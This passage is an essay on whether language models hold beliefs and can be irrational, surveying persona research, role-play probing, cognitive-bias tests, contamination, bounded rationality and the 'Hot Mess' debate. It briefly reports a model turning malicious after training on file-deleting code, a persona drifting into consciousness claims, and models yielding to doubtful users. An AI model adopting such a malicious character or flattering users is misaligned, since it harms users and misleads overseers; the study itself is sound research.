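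The other half of the variation is harder to excuse because it arose between copies of the same conversation, which shared the same reasoning and evidence. If the conversation is the subject, its belief is either imprecise or hard to infer from a single answer. Researchers can also copy conversations to look for incoherence without comparing unrelated ones. For example, they could copy a conversation just after the model has reasoned about the weather, then ask one copy for the chance of rain and offer the ticket to the other.

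### A character that persists

In their 2023 role-play account, Shanahan and colleagues describe a language model as something like a simulator, which can produce a physician, a villain or a conspiracy theorist depending on the text it receives. This seems to leave little that a standard of rationality could apply to. The simulator is quite unlike a person, and the characters may be too numerous and short-lived to have beliefs of their own.

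In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, gave one character a larger role in an account they call the persona selection model. As Beckmann and Butlin describe it, a language model learns in pre-training to infer what kind of person would have written a text, because this helps it predict the next word. Post-training then makes the model favour the helpful assistant but doesn't remove the other characters. Anthropic also bases Claude's post-training on a constitution that describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. The constitution shows what Anthropic is aiming for, but we need other evidence to know whether training has produced a stable character.

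Some of that evidence comes from persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to personality traits. Pushing the activations along one of these directions changes the model's personality across many subjects. Ordinary training can have a similar effect by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, and it then named Hitler when asked whom it would invite to dinner. The training data didn't mention dinner guests, so Beckmann and Butlin infer that the training made the model switch to a malicious character that the weights could already produce.

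A character can also change during a conversation. Some users believe they have awakened a conscious being through long conversations with a chatbot, and Chalmers calls this being "Aura". Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's activations were from those of its usual assistant character, and found that the distance grew as a conversation led the model to make claims like Aura's. The model stopped making these claims when they kept its activations close to the assistant's.

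Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had taken on the character of Aura and left the text unchanged, but edited the internal results the network had stored from its earlier replies. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and a "language model" with it. This is a small, preliminary experiment on one model, but it suggests that the character depends on something in the network as well as on the text.

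One way to make a character the subject is the instance-persona view, in which a mind is the part of one conversation where a single character is active. If the assistant denies being conscious and Aura, a character it adopts later in the conversation, claims to be, then two minds have spoken and neither has contradicted itself. Those who treat the whole conversation as the subject can reply that people survive drastic changes of personality. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod went through his head, but we usually think of him as one man with a brain injury. Aura can also draw on everything the assistant said, much as Gage kept his memories.

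The instance-persona view yields minds with coherent values, but it splits the subject more than any of the other candidates. On this view, contradictions between conversations aren't failures of rationality, and neither are contradictions within a conversation if the character changes. Any contradiction could then be explained away as a change of character, unless we require independent evidence that the character changed. Measurements like Lu and colleagues' could provide this evidence. If the activations stayed close to the assistant's while the chatbot said "60%" and declined the ticket, we couldn't attribute the mismatch to a second character.

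In the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a character's behaviour wherever that character appears. All of a model's conversations as the assistant then belong to one mind. Beckmann and Butlin imagine a user who grows attached to a character called Aura, loses the account and coaxes the same model into becoming Aura again. Intuitively, the user has recovered an old companion, even though the new Aura remembers nothing.

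This makes contradictory beliefs easy to produce. Two users could give Aura credible but incompatible accounts of a recent event, and a single mind would believe both. Beckmann and Butlin compare this with a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. That comparison reasonably excuses the contradiction when the users supply different evidence, but not when an assistant answers 60% in one conversation and 30% in another, and both contain only the same question.

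The model-persona view therefore satisfies both demands fairly well in principle, because a character is more stable than the whole model and we can still compare its answers across conversations. But the characters need clear boundaries for us to tell when the same one has returned. The evidence for such boundaries is limited, because the main attempt to map a model's characters used 275 roles and three fairly small open models. No memory or other psychological connection links the conversations either, so the assistant in one can't detect that it is contradicting what it said in another.

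### Acting and believing

The sister and brother in the haunted house may not be characters in this sense. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish lasting characters from the shallow roles a character plays, such as the role of Charles Darwin. If the assistant is playing both siblings, it is like the actor, and its contradictory statements needn't express contradictory beliefs. We can test this by looking for changes inside the network when a model takes on a role.

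Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, did so for ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. They collected false statements that each would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that light travels through an invisible aether, and used probes to measure how strongly the model represented them as true. They set the scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

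When prompted to play a character, Llama 3.3 70B answered every question about its identity in character, but its representations of truth changed little. The next table shows the effects of training the same model in three ways. The method in the middle row used a written description of the character's outlook, examples of its answers and the character's descriptions of itself. The last column shows how often the model relied on a false claim when answering a further question.

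| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Fuller character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Narrow training that made the model malicious | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because the researchers tested the malicious model on different statements. Its shift of 0.28 is for statements about historical atrocities. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may detect how likely a statement is to appear, or how well it fits with other statements, rather than whether the model believes it. Even so, the first two rows suggest that a model can go from acting a part to something closer to believing what it says.

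A long conversation may have a similar effect. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examined a role-play about chakras in which the model ended up describing itself as a god. The model's representations of what is factual could change dramatically during such conversations, but stayed roughly the same for generic questions. The model may have come to believe what it said in the role, or the representations may track what fits the conversation.

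In the haunted house example, a researcher could probe the statement about the ghost while the model plays each sibling. If the statement looks equally false both times, one subject is probably acting two parts. Pretence is a less plausible excuse for the assistant's inconsistencies, because training establishes that character much more thoroughly than a prompt could. If the assistant is only a role, some other subject must be playing it, and nobody has yet identified one with more stable beliefs than the assistant's.

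## When is an incoherent answer an irrational one?

Suppose a user asks an assistant how likely rain is in Oxford tomorrow, and the assistant says 60%. A few messages later, the user asks how likely it is to stay dry, and the assistant says 60% again. The two answers should add up to 100%. The same character gave both in the same conversation, using the same weights, so we can't say that two subjects disagreed. But the conflict has at least six other possible explanations, and not all of them would make the assistant irrational.

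### Noise, misreading and wording

The simplest explanation for the conflict is sampling noise. Perhaps the assistant's answers about dry weather average 40%, and the user happened to get a high one. Researchers can check by copying the conversation just before each question and asking the question many times. If the answers average 60% and 40%, sampling noise caused the conflict. If both average 60%, the conflict has another cause.

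The assistant may also have misread a question. If it took "rain tomorrow" to include the night and "stay dry" to mean the daytime, both answers could be correct. Researchers can ask it to restate each question, or they can define the event exactly, for example as at least 0.2 mm of rain at a named weather station between midnight and midnight. *Rationality and the experimental study of reasoning* (Politzer, 2004) similarly attributes some of people's apparently poor performance in reasoning experiments to communication problems between experimenters and participants.

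A third possibility is that the assistant gives about 60% to whatever outcome a question names. To test this, researchers can ask about rain in several ways, such as whether it will be wet or will fail to stay dry, and do the same for dry weather. If rewording a question changes the answer as much as switching between rain and dry weather does, the assistant may have no stable credence in rain that could conflict with anything.

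*R.U.Psycho?* (2025) tested for this kind of inconsistency with the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. Each model had to say whether diverting the trolley was morally permissible, whether it would do so, and whether it would make the equivalent choice in a story about an airplane crash. Only Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B were consistent across all three versions. Some models called the act permissible but didn't choose it, which isn't a contradiction, because people needn't do everything that is permissible. Others called it impermissible but chose it anyway, which is harder to defend.

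### Copying human mistakes

The assistant may have learned people's mistakes about probability from its training text. If so, its errors should go in the same direction as theirs. Psychologists' tests of cognitive bias are useful for checking this because decades of experiments have established which way people usually err.

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave GPT-3 twelve classic problems. In one, Linda is outspoken, bright and politically active, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Like most people, GPT-3 chose the second option, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. It got six of the twelve problems right and made a common human mistake on the other six. But small changes to the problems produced errors that people wouldn't make.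 In a problem where 15% of a city's cabs were blue and 85% were green, GPT-3 put the probability that a cab in an accident was black at 20%.

Later models also made errors that people don't usually make. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models twelve tasks, ten times each. The table shows four of the models and leaves out refusals and correct answers with faulty reasoning.

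| Model | Correct, with sound reasoning | Typical human error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 4.2% | 15.0% |
| Claude 2 | 55.0% | 12.5% | 21.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.2% | 21.7% | 44.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.5% | 16.7% | 60.8% |

All seven models made fewer typically human errors than errors of other kinds. One task was the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Llama 2 7B wrote that the contestant would lose by staying and win by switching, then concluded that it didn't matter which she did. It is unlikely to have copied this contradiction from a person. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi treat the variation between a model's ten answers as a further type of irrationality, but some of it may only be sampling noise.

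By 2025, the tests had become much larger. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) collected more than 2.8 million responses from 45 models to scenarios covering eight biases. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, reports that between 18% and 57% of those responses were consistent with a bias. This doesn't show that the models share people's biases, because a model that chose at random would sometimes give the biased answer too.

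Kraishan's own study also measures the direction of the errors. It covers seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, though none was among the strongest available when the study came out. Each scenario has two versions, and one contains a feature that supposedly shouldn't affect the answer, such as an irrelevant number. The models choose from a numbered scale, and the score is

(average choice with the feature − average choice without it) ÷ (number of options − 1).

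If the average moves from 5 to 7 on an 11-point scale, the size of the score is 0.2. Kraishan makes the score positive if people tend to move in the same direction and negative if they tend to move in the opposite direction.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Move an estimate towards an irrelevant number | +0.163 |
| Framing | Choose differently when equal results appear as gains or losses | −0.336 |
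| Loss aversion | Weigh losses more heavily than equal gains | −0.586 |
| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 |
| Escalation | Keep investing in a failing plan | −0.070 |
| Availability | Overrate events that come easily to mind | −0.035 |

With only five scenarios for each bias, the results were statistically reliable only for anchoring and framing. But in all seven models, the score was positive for anchoring and negative for framing, loss aversion, confirmation and escalation. If the models were just copying people, all six scores should have been positive. Post-training may have taught them to overcorrect for well-known human mistakes. Some of the negative scores may not reflect mistakes. Kraishan notes that an agent that maximises expected value would produce the reversed pattern for loss aversion on these choices. If that is right, the two versions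 of those scenarios differ in a way that matters, and the models were right to respond to the difference.

Copying therefore looks like a poor general explanation of errors in recent models, although it may still explain anchoring. A more direct test is to remove the words that could trigger a familiar mistake. *Meaningless is better* (2024) replaced bias-inducing words with meaningless strings and found that logical reasoning improved. Copying would explain this improvement, but the words might also have interfered with reasoning in some other way.

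### Contaminated tests

The classic problems are in many textbooks and web pages, so models' training data probably includes them and their answers. This contamination seems to explain GPT-3's response to a famous puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball. The usual wrong answer is that the ball costs 10 cents. When Binz and Schulz garbled the puzzle to read "The bat costs $1.00 more than the bat", GPT-3 still answered 10 cents. Contamination can make a model look more rational than it is if it has memorized the correct answer, or less rational if it has memorized the usual mistake.

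Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers mostly look for contamination by rewording questions. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares each question with a paraphrase that requires the same skill. A model that has the skill should do equally well on both, while a model that memorised the original should do better on it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded 100 questions from the MMLU exam to refer to things indirectly. Six models scored an average of 7.0 percentage points lower on the reworded questions, and 19.8 points lower on those about law. Some of this drop could come from the indirect wording, which makes a question harder even for someone who has never seen the original.

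New models know some published psychological tests very well. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025), models tried to match a target score on one questionnaire. GPT-4o missed by 0.86 on average and GPT-5 by 0.01. A model that can produce any target score can give the answers of a very rational person without being rational.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) warns against demanding too much novelty in test problems. A small variation on a published problem may not be new enough to rule out contamination, but people's performance also depends on how a problem is worded and whether they have seen it before. We don't conclude that a student can't reason because she practised on similar problems. The question about rain in Oxford tomorrow has an advantage because no textbook contains the answer, and researchers can check the two responses against each other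 without knowing whether it will rain.

### Limited computation

The assistant may have contradicted itself because it had too little computation to check every answer against every other. The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people lack the time and knowledge to maximise expected utility, so they settle for options that are good enough. He called this bounded rationality. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later proposed bounded optimality, a standard for whole programs instead of single decisions. A program meets it if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average in the same environment.

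Resource-rational analysis, developed by the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, uses a similar idea to explain people's errors. It assumes that the mind makes the best use of its limited resources, by maximising

expected utility of the decision − cost of the thinking.

In the Bayesian Sampler, the theory of human probability judgement that Zhu and Griffiths apply to language models, imagining more cases can reduce incoherence. In the earlier example, eight imagined cases and two made-up ones produced an error of 0.10 in an identity with two plus terms and one minus term. The error in such an identity is k ÷ (N + 2k) for N imagined and 2k made-up cases. With k = 1, it is 0.5 if the person imagines no cases and 0.025 if she imagines 38. At some point, imagining another case isn't worth the effort. But the theory can't explain why the assistant answers 60% for both rain and dry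 weather. It predicts that the two answers will add up to 100% on average, however many cases are imagined, because it raises one answer by as much as it lowers the other.

If limited computation causes the conflict, the conflict should shrink when the assistant reasons for longer or uses a calculator. Reasoning helped greatly with the calculations in Filbry and colleagues' protein worlds, but not with the biases in Kraishan's study. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as biased with several hundred tokens of reasoning as with none, and longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce anchoring. Telling models to repeat every number in the prompt reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, which could be due to chance.

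Bounded optimality suits language models well, because researchers can count the tokens a model uses but can only estimate a person's mental effort. Resource-rational analysis is riskier to apply, because it assumes that the mind is well adapted to the problems it faces. Training adapted the model to predicting text and pleasing raters, so an error in a medical decision may be an efficient solution to one of those problems instead. Simon's idea applies only if something, such as training or the prompt, determines what counts as good enough for the model. A person also bears the effort of their own thinking, whereas a company or a user pays for a model's tokens.

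Limited computation is a weak excuse in the rain example. When the assistant gave its second answer, the first was in its context window, and subtracting 60 from 100 takes almost no work.

### A conflict within the model

If the conflict remains after all these tests, the assistant may have one internal state that represents rain as likely and another that represents dry weather as likely. Researchers could confirm this by altering each state in turn and checking whether the assistant stops buying the corresponding ticket, as in the test based on Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use.

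In 1981, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment could show that people are irrational in this way. He borrowed linguistics' distinction between competence, the rules someone has mastered, and performance, how she applies them, which can suffer when she is tired or distracted. In his view, the norms of good reasoning systematize ordinary people's intuitions. A theory of people's competence has to predict the same intuitions, so it must include the right norms. He concluded that wrong answers come from slips in performance, ignorance, or mistakes by the experimenters. *Reason and Rationality* describes the opposite, pessimistic interpretation, on which people lack the competence for many reasoning tasks and rely on simple rules of thumb.

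The distinction between competence and performance is useful for models. If the assistant can state that a 60% chance of rain leaves a 40% chance of dry weather, it has the competence, and its incoherent answer was a failure of performance. But Cohen's guarantee doesn't apply to models, because nobody bases the norms of reasoning on a model's intuitions, so an experiment could show that a model lacks a competence. What counts as a slip is also less clear for a model than for a person. Tiredness interferes with a person's reasoning from outside, whereas a model's tendency to agree with the question is as much a part of its weights as its ability to subtract.

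People are often better at recognising a good conclusion than at reaching one. Dawes (2000), in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification*, suggests that this is because they often fail to think of the whole problem when looking for an answer. The assistant may similarly have considered dry weather without recalling what it had said about rain. The user can test this by showing the assistant both answers and asking whether both can be right.

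Davidson thought that only a largely rational mind could be irrational. We can't say that two beliefs conflict without knowing what each is about, which we learn from how it fits with many other beliefs. To explain how someone could hold conflicting beliefs, he suggested that a mind has partly separate divisions, so a belief in one may never be checked against contrary evidence in another. This idea applies naturally to language models, which may use many narrow mechanisms that are seldom checked against each other.

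A competent reasoner's mistakes may not be irrational. Evans, in *Rationality and the illusion of choice* (2014), points out that psychologists who study reasoning often treat wrong answers as irrational, while those who study other mental abilities treat them as signs of limited efficiency. Guenther and Olson (2014), in *Sound mind, irrational behavior?*, defend the practice in reasoning research. Evans's caution seems right for most errors in bias tests, since a logic puzzle that a model fails may just have been too hard for it. The rain example is different because the assistant's own first answer was enough to show that its second couldn't also be right.

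### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide a forecaster's errors into those it makes consistently and those that vary from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance.

A model's bias is the gap between its average answer and the correct one, and its variance is the average squared distance of its answers from their average. Suppose the best forecast gives a 60% chance of rain, so the correct answer for the chance of dry weather is 40%. Model A's answer is always 60%, while Model B's is 20% half the time and 60% the other half.

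| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 60% | 40% |
| Bias² | 20² = 400 | 0 |
| Variance | 0 | 400 |
| Error | 400 | 400 |
| Variance ÷ error | 0 | 1 |

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, call the ratio in the last row error-incoherence. They ask whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, like Model A, or by behaving erratically, like Model B. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question.

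On questions where the models reasoned for longer, more of their error came from variance. Harder questions might simply make models less consistent, so the researchers also split each question's samples at the median length. The longer samples were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but more of their error came from variance. In larger Qwen3 models, the share of variance fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced variance in proportion to the number averaged and left bias unchanged. Averaging four would cut Model B's variance from 400 to 100, but it wouldn't help Model A.

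Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of future systems may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a stable but unwanted goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that "incoherence" normally means something else. Under the paper's measure, a nearly perfect model gets the worst possible score if its few errors are random, and a broken model that always gives the same answer gets the best. The post also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were no less coherent than smaller ones. In the discussion, the researchers accepted that the term had caused confusion, and one suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. They revised their blog post but defended the result about length. They also argued that random errors are less worrying than consistent ones, because copies of an erratic model wouldn't all pursue the same unwanted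 goal.

The critics are right about the word "incoherence". If Model A also says 60% when asked about rain, it contradicts itself every time, like the assistant, but its error-incoherence is 0. Model B's score is 1, although its average answers could be coherent. The measure detects noise well, the first of the six explanations, but it can't detect a steady conflict between two answers.

Other critics accept the result about length but question its cause. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers seem plausible than a short one can, in which case the effect would come from the questions rather than the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes a model that loses track of something it read earlier, one that fails to look for information it needs, and one that considers everything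 relevant and still chooses badly. It proposes repeating the earlier information just before the decision, then offering a way to get more, and seeing which failures remain. In the rain conversation, the user could repeat the assistant's first answer just before asking about dry weather. If the assistant then said 40%, it had probably lost track of that answer in the original conversation.

### Three definitions of an irrational model

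Researchers and philosophers could mean at least three things by calling a model irrational:

- **Violation.** It breaks norms of coherence that apply to it.
- **Non-correction.** It fails to correct a conflict that it can recognise.
- **Underperformance.** It does worse by its own ends, or those it has been given, than it could with its resources.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi use a broad form of the violation definition, since they count any agent as irrational if it doesn't reason by the rules of logic and probability. The extra condition that the norms must apply to the model excludes toasters, and perhaps models trained only to predict text. By this definition, the assistant is irrational if its two answers each express a credence of 0.6 and those credences are supposed to be accurate, whether or not it could have noticed the conflict. The definition is clear but very demanding, because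 even credences of 0.60 and 0.41 violate the norm. Every person would be irrational by this standard, so it is more useful for measuring how incoherent a model is than for dividing models into rational and irrational ones.

The non-correction definition is closer to what people usually mean when they call someone irrational. To apply it, the user shows the assistant both answers and asks whether they can both be right. If the assistant says no but keeps using both, it counts as irrational. If it changes one, it may have recognised the conflict, or it may have given in to a user who sounded doubtful. Researchers can distinguish these by asking the same question about compatible answers, such as 60% and 40%, which a model that understands the problem should leave alone. One drawback is that a model too confused to see any contradiction does not count as irrational. The definition also has to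 specify how much prompting is allowed, since the assistant had both answers in view from the start and didn't object.

The underperformance definition is about results. Schurz and Hertwig's *Cognitive Success* defends a consequentialist account of this kind for human thinking. If the user only wanted to know whether to take an umbrella, the assistant's second answer may have done no harm. If the assistant's task was to give accurate probabilities, 50% and 50% would have been better, with a Brier score of 0.50 instead of 0.52 whether or not it rains. If it paid 60 cents each for two tickets, one paying a dollar if it rains and the other paying a dollar if it stays dry, it would lose 20 cents for certain.

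This definition allows for limited computation, but it is unclear what a model "could" do. The assistant could have reasoned for longer or averaged several answers with the same weights. The same hardware could also have run a better model with other weights, but judging the answer by that standard would criticize the developers. The definition must also require that the model has ends, or has adopted the ones it was given, to exclude satnavs.

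The three definitions disagree about the assistant, depending on what the tests find:

| Result of the tests | Violation | Non-correction | Underperformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers average 60% and 40%, and the assistant corrects the odd slip | No | No | Only if slips are costly and cheap to avoid |
| Both average 60%, and it can't see the conflict when shown | Yes | No | Only if longer reasoning or another available method would help |
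| Both average 60%, and it sees the conflict but keeps using both answers | Yes | Yes | Only if the conflict makes its results worse |

The last row describes the clearest case of irrationality. To find one, researchers would have to rule out noise, misreading and wording as causes of the incoherence, then show the assistant its own answers and see how it responds. Most tests of cognitive bias compare a model's answers to separate prompts without showing it those answers or letting it revise them.
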